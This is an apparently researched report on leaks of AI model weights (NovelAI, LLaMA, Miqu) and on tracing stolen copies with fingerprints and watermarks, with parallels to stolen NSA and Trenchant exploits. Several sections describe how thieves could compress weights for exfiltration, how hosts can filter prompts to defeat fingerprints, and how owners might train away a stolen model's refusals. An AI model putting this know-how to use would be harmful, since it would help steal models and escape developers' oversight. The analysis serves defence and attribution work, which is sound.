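In the note, the leaker answers the question "Who are you?" with "Anonymous". They also signed the release with a cryptographic key, which lets anyone check that two messages came from the same source but does not by itself identify anyone. If the leaker ever uses the key to sign something under another name, investigators can connect the two names. If the police find the private half of the key on a suspect's computer, that will be very good evidence.

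The leaker distributed the files as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server, and urged everyone to keep sharing. Anlatan then filed complaints against people who passed the files on. On 12 November it complained to Google about online notebooks that distributed the model, according to notices quoted in a Hugging Face discussion thread. At the end of the month, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the leaked files and contained some of the company's code, along with 23 copies made by other users. Anlatan had caught the same account once before. It accused the account's owner of distributing the model but not of breaking in, and wrote "N/a" where GitHub's form asked for the alleged infringer's contact details.

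NovelAI also accused the developer known as AUTOMATIC1111, who wrote a popular program for running image models, of stealing its code. Analytics India Magazine says his code was public before NovelAI's. The dispute was about copied code and did not help identify the intruder. It is easier to accuse a developer with a well-known alias than someone who signs as "Anonymous".

The files soon became part of other people's software. Genius Society writes that many ready-made packages for generating images at home combined AUTOMATIC1111's program with NovelAI's weights. People also suspected that community models were derived from the leaked weights. In the Hugging Face thread, an anonymous poster claims that the publisher of one such model, Anything V3, confessed to copyright infringement, but others dismiss the post as spam and the claim is left unresolved.

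Zhang, Yuan and Xiong came closest to observing the users, though only in aggregate. They studied Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists. China had no comparable image service at the time, and foreign ones were hard to reach, so the leak gave many people there their first access to such a model. They compared full-body anime characters, which NovelAI's model draws well, with wallpapers, which it doesn't. They report that after the leak, the price of the characters fell by 64% relative to wallpapers and orders rose by 121%. However, they read logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. Converted properly, the estimates imply that prices fell by about 47% and orders more than tripled. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders placed after it. But the data don't show which artists or customers used the leaked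 model, or whether some of them used another free one.

According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, the company has since released the weights of its early anime models itself, so a person found with the main files today may have obtained them lawfully. The official release leaves out some components, so a fuller copy might still point to the leak.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and granted researchers access to the weights case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday, 2 March, while CyberScoop dates it to Friday, 3 March. According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

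"llamanon" is a weaker lead than the GitHub accounts in the Storm-2139 case, because anybody can type any name into a 4chan post. Unlike Anlatan, Meta had a list of the people it had approved. The leaker was probably on it or knew someone who was, though an outsider could have broken into an approved researcher's computer. But if Meta gave everyone identical files, the leaked model would not show whose copy it came from.

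An interview published alongside Vincent's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) shows that having LLaMA's files is little evidence of how someone got them. The Verge asked shawwn, a developer who had been posting about LLaMA, to confirm that he had downloaded it from 4chan. "I downloaded it from Facebook, actually," he replied. Someone else asked Meta on GitHub to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page. That person's GitHub account made them easier to find than llamanon, but the request proves only that they had seen the link.

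In its statement to Vice, Meta didn't deny the leak, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to the weights. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before the release. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, and worried about fraud, malware and harassment. The senators directed their questions to the company that had lost control of the model, a party they could identify.

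Most of the later users who became known had no reason to hide. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford researchers had announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had trained to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. The article predicted that "bad actors" would simply use the leaked copy, which they could do without telling Meta.

### Miqu, January 2024

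In late January 2024, an account called "miqudev" uploaded a language model, Miqu, to Hugging Face. An anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Early tests suggested Miqu was at least as good as Mixtral, the best model the French company Mistral then offered for download. People began to suspect that Miqu was also Mistral's, and some thought the company had leaked it on purpose.

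By 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had responded on X. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it stored its numbers less precisely to save memory, and watermarked with a message hidden in the weights.

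Mensch therefore gave the leaker's position but named neither the person nor the employer. He also didn't explain how Mistral knew. Mistral could have used the watermark to identify the customer if each customer's copy was marked differently. Otherwise, the watermark would only have confirmed that the model was Mistral's, and the company would have needed other evidence, such as a confession or the customer's own inquiry. Outsiders have only Mensch's word that the model was old and the leak was someone else's fault. Those claims are convenient for Mistral, but he also had to admit that a customer had let the company down, and there is no obvious reason to disbelieve him.

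Someone, apparently Mensch himself, proposed an edit to the model's page titled "Might consider attribution", meaning credit for Mistral, rather than demanding that miqudev take the model down. In the discussion that followed on Hugging Face, one user joked that they would need the leaker's name "for attribution", but nobody gave it. Another thought the culprit would be easy to find because Mistral's team was so small, although Mensch had said the leaker worked for a customer.

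A few people in the same thread said they were using Miqu. One was running it on a rented server for $30 a month. Others had already converted the file back to a more precise format, which makes it larger but can't restore the detail that quantisation removed. In a separate Hugging Face discussion on a re-upload of the model, a commenter argued that Mistral could build a better model for less than it would cost to sue everyone who had a copy.

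### Where the trail ends

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 October 2022 | 2 or 3 March 2023 | Late January 2024 |
| Route | Intrusion | Probably a licensed recipient | A customer's employee |
| Name used for the release | "Anonymous", with a signing key | "llamanon" | "miqudev" |
| Natural suspects | Almost anyone online | Approved researchers and their contacts | Staff of a few customers |
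| What the public learned about the leaker | Nothing beyond the key | Nothing beyond the alias | Position, from Mensch |

The three cases suggest that a developer is more likely to find the leaker if few people had the weights before the leak. Anlatan had to look for a stranger, whereas Mistral could start with a short list of customers. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the differences in what the public learned may partly reflect how much each company chose to say.

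A short list of customers with access helps investigators only until the file is public. Suppose the police find Miqu on a fraudster's laptop in March 2024. Two months earlier, they would have had good reason to ask which of Mistral's customers he knew. Now he can say he downloaded it from Hugging Face, like thousands of others, and nothing in the file would show otherwise. There was no sale, so there is no payment to trace, and he never had to log in to Mistral's service to use it. Even a watermark unique to one customer would lead back to that customer's employee, who had probably never heard of the fraudster.

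People who share a torrent can see one another's network addresses, and a website may log who downloads a file. An investigator who had watched the LLaMA torrent in its first hours could have collected a list of addresses, perhaps including the leaker's. But a download doesn't prove use, and the list would not include anyone who copied the files from a friend's disk.

A thief can also use a public leak to protect an earlier buyer. If he sells the weights privately and publishes them a month later, the buyer's copy stops being suspicious unless an investigator can show that the buyer had it before the leak. There's no evidence that this happened with any of the three models. But the date of a public leak is only the latest possible date of the theft, and investigators shouldn't assume that nobody else had a copy before then.

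### Who could steal a closely guarded model

NovelAI kept its model as a commercial secret but was a small company, and Meta and Mistral had already given their weights to outsiders. A large developer that keeps its best model to itself is a harder target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack such a developer, including stealing passwords, tampering with software or hardware before it reaches the company, getting into a data centre, and bribing or threatening staff.

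Nevo and colleagues also divided attackers into five levels of ability, to show how much protection each level calls for. The lowest three are amateurs, professional hackers working alone, and criminal syndicates and insiders. The top two are for the most capable state agencies, first in their ordinary operations and then in the few they treat as top priorities. The scale is also useful to investigators, since a theft that required tampering with hardware would rule out most amateurs.

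The method of theft would reveal much less about an insider. An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need a syndicate's skills, and the LLaMA and Miqu leaks probably required no break-in. The method also wouldn't identify the buyer, since a poorly skilled employee could sell to a very capable state.

### Would anybody buy the weights?

None of the three leaks is known to have involved a sale. Two incidents in 2026 were not thefts of weights, though they can sound like it. According to Fortune, the outsiders who reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview had access to a running model, not a copy of it. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* describes the accidental release of about 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, which is software for working with Claude and doesn't contain the model itself.

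None of these cases is a confirmed theft and sale of a closed frontier model's weights. But they are only a handful of incidents, so they can't establish that no such sale had come to light by December 2026, let alone that none had taken place. Whether a market for stolen weights is likely depends largely on what a buyer would gain over the alternatives.

Most criminals would gain very little from buying a stolen model. A small model such as Miqu could run, slowly, on a $30 server, but a much larger one needs far more memory. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors holds only 640, so the buyer would need at least two servers and someone able to make them work together. A fraudster who wants a few thousand messages can rent a hijacked account for a few dollars or download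 a free model. The stolen copy will also fall behind as the developer keeps improving its model.

The seller has problems too. He has to convince the buyer that he holds the real weights without handing them over. He could let the buyer send test questions, but as with the relay services, the answers might come from an ordinary account with the provider. If he sends the file first, he may never get paid. After the sale, the buyer can compete with him by reselling the file or giving it away. Each negotiation also involves another person who might be a police officer, or who might publish the weights, which would let the developer check them for a watermark.

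These objections are strong against an open marketplace like Silver.inc's but much weaker against a single private sale to a rich buyer. A government's hackers might pay a great deal for a model that its developer can't monitor through logs or switch off. GTG-1002 would probably have escaped Anthropic's notice if it had used its own copy of Claude. The owner of a copy can also try to train away its refusals, or study it to improve their own model. Such a buyer may be able to afford two servers or even two hundred, and keeping the purchase secret preserves its value.

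A large criminal group might buy weights for a different reason, to rent out access. Its customers would share the cost of the hardware, and the developer would have no stolen key to revoke. NovelAI's spread in China suggests that demand can be high where the official service is hard to reach. But the group would have to advertise, and an investigator could pose as a customer and put a list of test questions to the model.

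A state able to use a frontier model may also be able to steal one, which is the strongest objection to the idea that states would buy stolen weights. But a state might still buy from an insider, who may offer in an afternoon what an agency would need months to steal from outside. If secret weights are sold, the most likely deal is probably between an employee and an intelligence service, perhaps through a middleman, rather than a listing on a criminal forum. Investigators might use the developer's access logs to trace the copying to the employee, but those logs would not show where the file went after he handed it over.

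## Fingerprints and watermarks that identify a stolen copy

Fingerprints and watermarks can show that a suspect model is a copy or descendant of a developer's stolen model, but not who is running it. If the developer marked each recipient's copy differently, those marks can also show which recipient's copy the suspect model came from.

A fingerprint is a property of a model, natural or planted, that lets someone recognise a copy or descendant. A watermark, such as the one in Miqu, is a message that the developer hides in the weights. Suppose a developer gives each of 1,000 business customers a differently marked copy, and later finds a website selling access to a model with customer 417's mark. The developer knows that the file came from customer 417's copy, but not who took it or how often it has changed hands, because every later copy carries the same mark. The developer still needs the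 hosting company's records or a payment trail to find out who runs the website.

A mark is therefore mainly a lead to the thief. How the developer can look for a mark depends on what the developer can access.

| Method | What the developer needs | Can it tell recipients' copies apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the weights | The suspect model's weights | Not if everyone received the same file |
| Secret prompts with planted answers | A way to send the model prompts | Yes, with a different set of prompts for each copy |
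| Bits written into the weights | The suspect model's weights | Yes, with a different message in each copy |
| Natural traces in the outputs | A way to send the model prompts | Not if everyone received the same file |

If the thief's customer runs the model privately, none of these methods helps until the police seize the computer or the file leaks.

### Comparing the weights

The weights in each layer of a model form tables of numbers, called matrices. If two files are identical, it is easy to tell that one is a copy. But a thief can retrain the model a little, which changes most of the numbers slightly, or rotate some of the matrices in a way that changes the numbers completely but leaves the model's answers the same. A useful method of comparison has to identify the copy after either change.

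*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) takes one matrix from each model, looks for the transformation that best aligns them, and calculates how likely two unrelated matrices would be to align that well. The result is a p-value rather than just a similarity score. The method doesn't require running either model, so it works on a modest computer.

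Unrelated models differ because training begins with random numbers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that traces of those starting numbers survive training. Models with different starting numbers remained distinguishable after training on the same data in the same order, and every saved stage of a model still matched its own starting point. This is good reason to attribute a match to shared ancestry rather than similar training data. However, the paper reports these matches at p < 0.01, and a test that only just met that threshold would wrongly match one in a hundred unrelated pairs.

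### Secret prompts with planted answers

Before sharing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to give unusual answers to a secret list of prompts. It can later send those prompts to a suspect model and count the matches, even if prompting is the only access it has.

The answers are hard to choose. A likely answer can't identify a stolen copy, because any model might give it, while training a model to give absurd answers to ordinary questions makes it worse at other tasks. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses answers between these extremes. A model writes a natural-sounding prompt and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The method skips the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. During training, it also mixes in ordinary text and repeatedly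 pulls the weights back towards their original values, so that the model changes as little as possible.

They planted 24,576 such answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with little loss of quality. When they used random answers to natural prompts, quality fell sharply after 256 answers. They then fine-tuned the marked models (trained them a little further) on a standard set of instructions, and more than 60% of 8,192 planted answers survived.

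A developer needs many fingerprint prompts because each test may use one up. The suspect model's operator sees incoming prompts and, once the developer has shown its evidence, knows which ones to block.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose the developer has ten secret prompts, and an innocent model gives the planted answer to each with probability 0.01. The developer claims a match if at least seven of the ten answers agree. There are 120 ways to choose seven prompts from ten, so the probability of exactly seven matches is

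120 × 0.01⁷ × 0.99³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹².

Eight, nine or ten matches are so much rarer that they barely change the total. An innocent model would therefore have about a 1.2 in a trillion chance of matching a particular code. If the developer compares the suspect model with the codes of 1,000 recipients, that chance rises by a factor of at most 1,000, so the probability of at least one false match is at most about 1.2 in a billion.

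The calculation multiplies 0.01 by itself seven times, which is valid only if the matches are independent. Suppose all ten planted answers in a code are the same obscure town. A model that tends to answer with that town might match all ten, so the chance of a false match would be about one in 100. With 1,000 codes like that, each built round a different town, an innocent model would match about ten.

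A developer can make an unrelated model's matches independent of one another by choosing each planted answer separately, at random and in secret. The suspect model's tendencies then can't be correlated with the developer's choices. But random choice doesn't make each match rare. When Nasery and colleagues pick from three candidates, this guarantees only that an unrelated model matches each answer with probability at most one in three. (In the original model, the average probability of the planted answer was 0.014.) At one in three, an unrelated model would match at least seven of ten answers about 2% of the time. A developer that wants a stronger guarantee has to choose from more candidates or use more prompts.

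A threshold of seven would also miss about 62% of real copies if fine-tuning erased each planted answer independently with probability 0.4. Lowering the threshold to four would reduce the misses to about 5%, but false matches would become far more common, at up to two in 1,000 across all the codes. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 40, the developer would almost never miss a real copy, and the chance of a false match would be below one in 10⁵⁰.

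All these figures give only the probability of a coincidental match. They don't account for a leaked list of prompts or a mistake in the developer's records of who received which code, either of which is much more likely than one in 10⁹.

### Bits written into the weights

A thief who has broken into a model server still has to get a very large file out unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how far the thief could compress that file first, and tests a watermark that might show when and where the theft happened.

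Ordinary compression must produce a model that runs quickly. A thief can compress the weights much further if he accepts a file that is unusable until he rebuilds the model and retrains it. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after retraining |
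|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Uncompressed | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | Uncompressed | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold if the weights started at the usual 16 bits. The larger model did much worse, perhaps because they retrained it on 50 million tokens instead of a billion.

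They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold, but they measured only how closely its rebuilt weights resembled the originals, not whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions. Their claim that compression could cut a theft from months to days also calls for caution. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, smuggled out inside text and images, their formula gives about 118 days without compression and just under four with 32-fold compression. But 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, which is lower than anything in the table.

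Their watermark is a 128-bit message that records a time and a place, such as the data centre that held the copy. The developer adds redundant bits to repair errors later, then spreads the encoded message across many randomly chosen weights in one layer, nudging each slightly up or down in a secret pattern. To read the message, the developer compares the suspect model's weights with the pattern and combines many nudges to recover each bit, since a single nudge reveals little. Writing the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor, so a server could in principle write a new one every time it loads the model. A developer that recovered the mark could compare its time with the server's access logs to look for the break-in.

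After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and Brown and colleagues recovered the whole message. (A code of the kind they used can normally repair about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%, so the actual error rate was probably well under 3%.)

The watermark was not tested against attempts to remove it, and the paper reports no test after its own compression. This is a serious gap because the thief in the paper first compresses the weights to about one bit each, then retrains on up to a billion tokens, about 800 times more than in the watermark test. Heavy compression discards fine detail in the weights, such as small nudges, so it is unknown whether the mark would survive this kind of theft.

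### Natural traces in the outputs

A developer that planted no identifying mark in its model can still look for patterns in the model's answers. When many people ask a model to name a random word, it gives some words far more often than others, and the most common words differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) turns this into a test by collecting one-token answers from two models and comparing how often each answer appears. Some audits of relay services relied on similar patterns.

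The error rate is much higher than for planted answers. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test accepted 7.3% of false identity claims and rejected 7.3% of true ones. A suspect model compared with 1,000 unrelated models would match about 73 of them by mistake. The test is still accurate enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Heavy retraining can also change a model's habits. Nvidia openly built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the test placed it closer to Qwen models than to any version of Llama. The test did correctly place another model, which its developer had trained from DeepSeek's V3, nearest to three versions of DeepSeek.

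### What a thief can change

Quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, is probably a developer's smallest concern at ordinary levels, because it resembles adding a little noise to every weight. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared ten known descendants of Qwen models with their parents, and the similarity scores stayed above 0.99 after noise was added. Brown and colleagues describe far harsher compression.

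Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by averaging them. This dilutes each model's mark and makes a match harder to interpret. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on another fingerprint, includes in its tests a Japanese model merged from three others. A perfect test would show that it derives from all three, but perhaps only one of their developers would have a complaint. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares samples of weights, therefore has a separate verdict for merges.

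Distillation avoids weight marks because the copied model's weights never enter the new one. The *AttnDiff* test cases include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its own R1. The test is meant to identify Qwen as the ancestor, since the weights came from Qwen. Planted answers wouldn't carry over either, unless the distiller happened to use the secret prompts.

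A thief who rents out a stolen model can also hide its fingerprint without changing the model, by screening prompts and altering answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting methods as a dishonest host who knows how a method works but not the secret prompts. Some of these prompts look so unnatural that the host can filter them out. The model often gives planted answers with suspiciously high confidence, so the host can detect and alter them. If the fingerprint is a statistical pattern in the text, the host can learn part of the pattern and suppress it.

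For eight of the ten methods, the best attack made every secret prompt fail. For the other two, it made 94% and 65% fail, so the abstract's claim of a complete bypass of all ten is too strong. The successful attacks usually reduced the model's measured quality by less than 10%, so ordinary users would have noticed little. One of the eight was the method for planting thousands of answers, which Nasery had helped to invent, so having more secret prompts doesn't help if the host can make them all fail.

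*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a better result for the developer. Its method searches for prompts that make a model prefer one word over another, and keeps both the prompts and the word pairs secret. Attackers who knew all the secrets could retrain a copy to escape detection completely, but those who knew only the general idea failed with nearly every copy. These attackers retrained the model but did not filter its prompts. Filtering might well work better, because computer-optimised prompts like these tend to look strange.

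Filters sit between the model and the person asking, so the planted answers are still in the weights. A police investigator who seizes the server can run the model without the filter and send the prompts again.

### Recipients who compare copies

Giving every recipient a different mark lets recipients work together to hide their marks. If three customers have copies with different secret prompts built in, they can run the copies side by side, see where the answers differ, and refuse to answer those prompts. Their shared service would then match none of their codes.

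In their paper on planting answers, Nasery and colleagues deal with this by letting the codes overlap. They considered 2,048 copies and about as many secret prompts, and put each prompt in each copy with probability 0.243, so each copy carries about 500 prompts. To trace a suspect model, the developer sends it every prompt. Each time a planted answer comes back, every copy that carries that prompt gets a point, and the developer names the copy with the most points as the source.

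If one customer acts alone and all the marks survive, his copy scores about 498, while an innocent customer's scores about 121 by chance. Three colluding customers can hide most of their marks by refusing to answer whenever their copies disagree. But all three copies share about 29 of the prompts, so the colluders have no reason to refuse those. Each colluder therefore scores about 29, compared with about seven for an innocent customer. In simulations with three colluders, the method identified at least one of them almost every time when there were more than 2,048 prompts.

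It may not name all three. The number of prompts needed to guarantee success also rises steeply with the size of the group. By Nasery and colleagues' formula, a fourth colluder multiplies that number by about 25, whereas going from 1,000 recipients to a million only roughly doubles it. They think large groups are unlikely, since a group of four has to run four models to answer each question.

How the developer allocates the prompts matters a great deal. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) has every pair of copies share at least two prompts. For 2,048 copies, that requires more than four million prompts, far more than anyone has shown a model can hold. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) applies collusion-resistant codes to text instead of weights, so each user's outputs carry a different mark. If someone used a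 stolen API key, the mark would presumably identify the account holder.

Recipients whose copies of a model carry different watermarks can collude by averaging their weights. *AquaLoRA* (2024) merged two image models watermarked with different strings of bits. The merged model almost always kept the bits on which the two strings agreed, and the other bits came out random. Two random strings agree on about half their bits, so the merged model should match each colluder's string on about 75% of bits and an innocent recipient's on about 50%.

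*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that colluders can easily produce a model that doesn't reliably match any of them. The two findings are compatible. A developer that requires a nearly perfect match will find nobody, but one that compares all recipients' scores may still see two that stand out, if the string is long enough. With 128 bits, each colluder would match on about 96 and an innocent recipient on about 64, and even among 1,000 innocent recipients few would come close to 96. The 2026 paper instead proposes marking the copies so that a merged model doesn't work properly.

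### Forged marks and false claims

We have assumed so far that the developer is honest. But a thief could claim to be the original owner of a stolen model, and a dishonest developer could accuse a rival that copied nothing.

Some watermarks are easy to forge. *FedSOV* (2023) shows that, with one earlier scheme, an attacker can work backwards from a finished model to a second watermark message that the test accepts as genuine, without changing any weights. The owner and the attacker then have equally good marks in the same file. *FedSOV* proposes tying the mark to a cryptographic signature, which an attacker can't derive by working backwards.

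A dated record can settle that dispute, because the forger made his mark later. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes a fraud that works despite such a record. A dishonest developer builds a fingerprint so general that many unrelated models will match it, then registers it with a trusted third party. When a competitor later releases a model, the fingerprint matches it and has the earlier date. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested this attack on three existing methods and found all three vulnerable.

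The best defence against false accusations is to leave the accuser as little choice as possible. *Hey, That's My Model!* uses a cryptographic function to calculate the planted answers from the secret questions, so the developer can't pick answers that it knows other models will give. A court could also ask to see the test run on many models that are certainly not copies.

Marks that identify recipients raise a further doubt, because the developer knows all the codes. Customer 417 could argue that the developer's staff leaked the copy, or that somebody who had seen the list of codes trained his code into another copy. The developer would be in a stronger position if it had sent him his copy once, deleted its own duplicate, and given the list to an outsider.

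### Pangu and Qwen

In the best-known public accusation based on a fingerprint, a group calling itself HonestAGI argued that Huawei had built its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had released the model's weights on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch. HonestAGI published its analysis on GitHub four days later. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-14B, so the accusation was of plagiarism and false statements and didn't involve a break-in.

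*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by measuring how widely the numbers in four attention matrices are spread in each layer. (Attention is the part of a model that relates words to one another.) This gives four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. After the curves are rescaled so that only their shapes matter, the method calculates how closely those of two models correlate, with 1 meaning the same shape. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored between 0.867 and 0.973 on the four curves, with an average of 0.927. Among twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

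A high score from this method is weak evidence on its own. The method reduces billions of weights to four short curves, and models with similar designs may have similar curves without any copying. The twelve models also make only 66 pairs, and many of the models were from the Qwen family. *Transformers Are Born Biased* identifies the method under its other name, PDF. In *Who Built This Model?*, the same method gave high scores even to models of independent origin, while two other methods gave those models scores near zero. According to *modelDNA*, people in the dispute argued for days over a bare score of 0.927 until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs. The tool therefore always reports those background scores, and its strongest verdict is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model.

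The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. But the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, and a company can reuse one without the other.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That would explain the copyright line but not the correlation.

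The analysis was later deleted from GitHub, The Decoder reported. Its author had claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, although the paper lists six names. The accuser's anonymity matters less here than in the Storm-2139 case, because both sets of weights are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

An outsider could run a better test by trying to line up the matrices themselves, as Zhang and Goldstein do, and reporting how likely the result would be for unrelated models. Huawei could also help its own case by releasing Pangu's starting weights and some early training checkpoints. If traces of the starting weights persist, as *Transformers Are Born Biased* reports, a model trained from scratch should match its own random starting weights, and a descendant of Qwen should match Qwen's.

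## Stolen software exploits: the Shadow Brokers and Trenchant cases

None of the cases so far follows stolen weights from the thief to a buyer and on to a misuse, but two cases of stolen exploits come much closer. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer or phone. Like a set of weights, it is a file that a thief can copy and sell more than once, and the thief may not know the person who eventually uses it. In the Shadow Brokers case, governments have named the users, but nobody has publicly established who the thief was. In the Trenchant case, the thief pleaded guilty, but the users are harder to identify.

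### The Shadow Brokers

On 13 August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some hacking tools online and announced an auction for more. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, the Russian security company Kaspersky's name for a very capable group of hackers that most researchers believed was the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Intercept soon found good evidence of the NSA link when it matched a 16-character string in one of the programs to an unpublished NSA manual leaked by Edward Snowden. Like a model's fingerprint, the string showed whose files these were but not who had taken them.

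The auction drew few bids, although the free sample had shown that the tools were real. The Shadow Brokers then gave more of them away, including EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. EternalBlue exploits a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it lets one infected machine infect others without anybody clicking on anything.

Four weeks later, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, where it encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine through an update to a popular accounting program and spreading to companies around the world. It also demanded a ransom, but its victims had no way to get their files back. The White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion.

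EternalBlue did not help identify who was behind either attack, because by then anybody could have downloaded it, so investigators had to rely on other evidence. An earlier version of WannaCry, from February 2017, had spread using stolen passwords two months before EternalBlue was released. It shared code with the tools of Lazarus, a hacking group tied to North Korea. That code was not in general circulation, so the overlap was much stronger evidence of who was responsible than the use of EternalBlue. The FBI also connected email accounts and network addresses to the group. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible, and the United States publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok.

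In February 2018 the British government said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, and the American government also blamed Russia. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Neither they nor Park has stood trial.

Attributing WannaCry and NotPetya did not help attribute the theft of the exploits they used. The people who wrote them didn't need to know the Shadow Brokers, just as someone who downloaded Miqu didn't need to know the employee who leaked it.

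### Two convicted insiders and some earlier users

Two people who went to prison for taking secret NSA material home could at first have looked like the source, but prosecutors charged neither with giving it to anyone. Harold Martin, a contractor, received nine years for keeping secret documents. Police arrested him two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post, and the group went on posting while he was in custody. Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, received five and a half years. Somebody could have stolen files from either man's home without his knowledge. Many officials and researchers suspected Russian intelligence, but nobody has published proof. The case against the GRU over NotPetya isn't proof, because its officers could have downloaded EternalBlue once it was public.

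The Shadow Brokers signed messages with a cryptographic key, as NovelAI's leaker did. The key links the messages to one alias, but public evidence does not identify who was behind that alias.

Other groups had some of these tools before the release. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group that researchers link to China, had been using a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar backdoor since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec thought it more likely that Buckeye had observed an NSA attack on a network and rebuilt the tool from the recorded traffic than that the same thief had sold it to them earlier. Buckeye's version differed from the published one, which fits Symantec's explanation. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, described a second group linked to China that had cloned a different NSA exploit by about 2014.

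An attacker has to send an exploit to the target, where somebody may capture it and reuse it. An early user of a stolen tool may therefore have had no dealings with the thief, or even with anyone who had. This is less of a problem with weights, because using a model doesn't send its weights anywhere.

| Link | Evidence | Confidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the NSA | Genuine NSA files, but no public account of how they got out | No public attribution | None for this theft |
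| Release by the Shadow Brokers | Messages signed with a cryptographic key | An alias only | None known |
| Use in WannaCry | Code shared with earlier Lazarus tools, email accounts, network addresses | "Highly likely" (UK) | Sanctions and a criminal charge, no trial |
| Use in NotPetya | Mostly unpublished intelligence, then an indictment | "Almost certainly" (UK) | Sanctions and six officers charged, no trial |

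### What Peter Williams sold

The Trenchant case resembles what seems to be the most plausible sale of model weights, a private deal between a trusted employee and a government-backed buyer. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. Its general manager was Peter Williams, an Australian. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals-intelligence agency, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

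In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. He admitted taking eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the eight items as "zero-day exploits", meaning that no patch existed for the flaws they used. The difference in wording could matter because an attack on a modern phone usually chains several exploits, each getting past one layer of protection. Eight components may therefore be fewer than eight working attacks.

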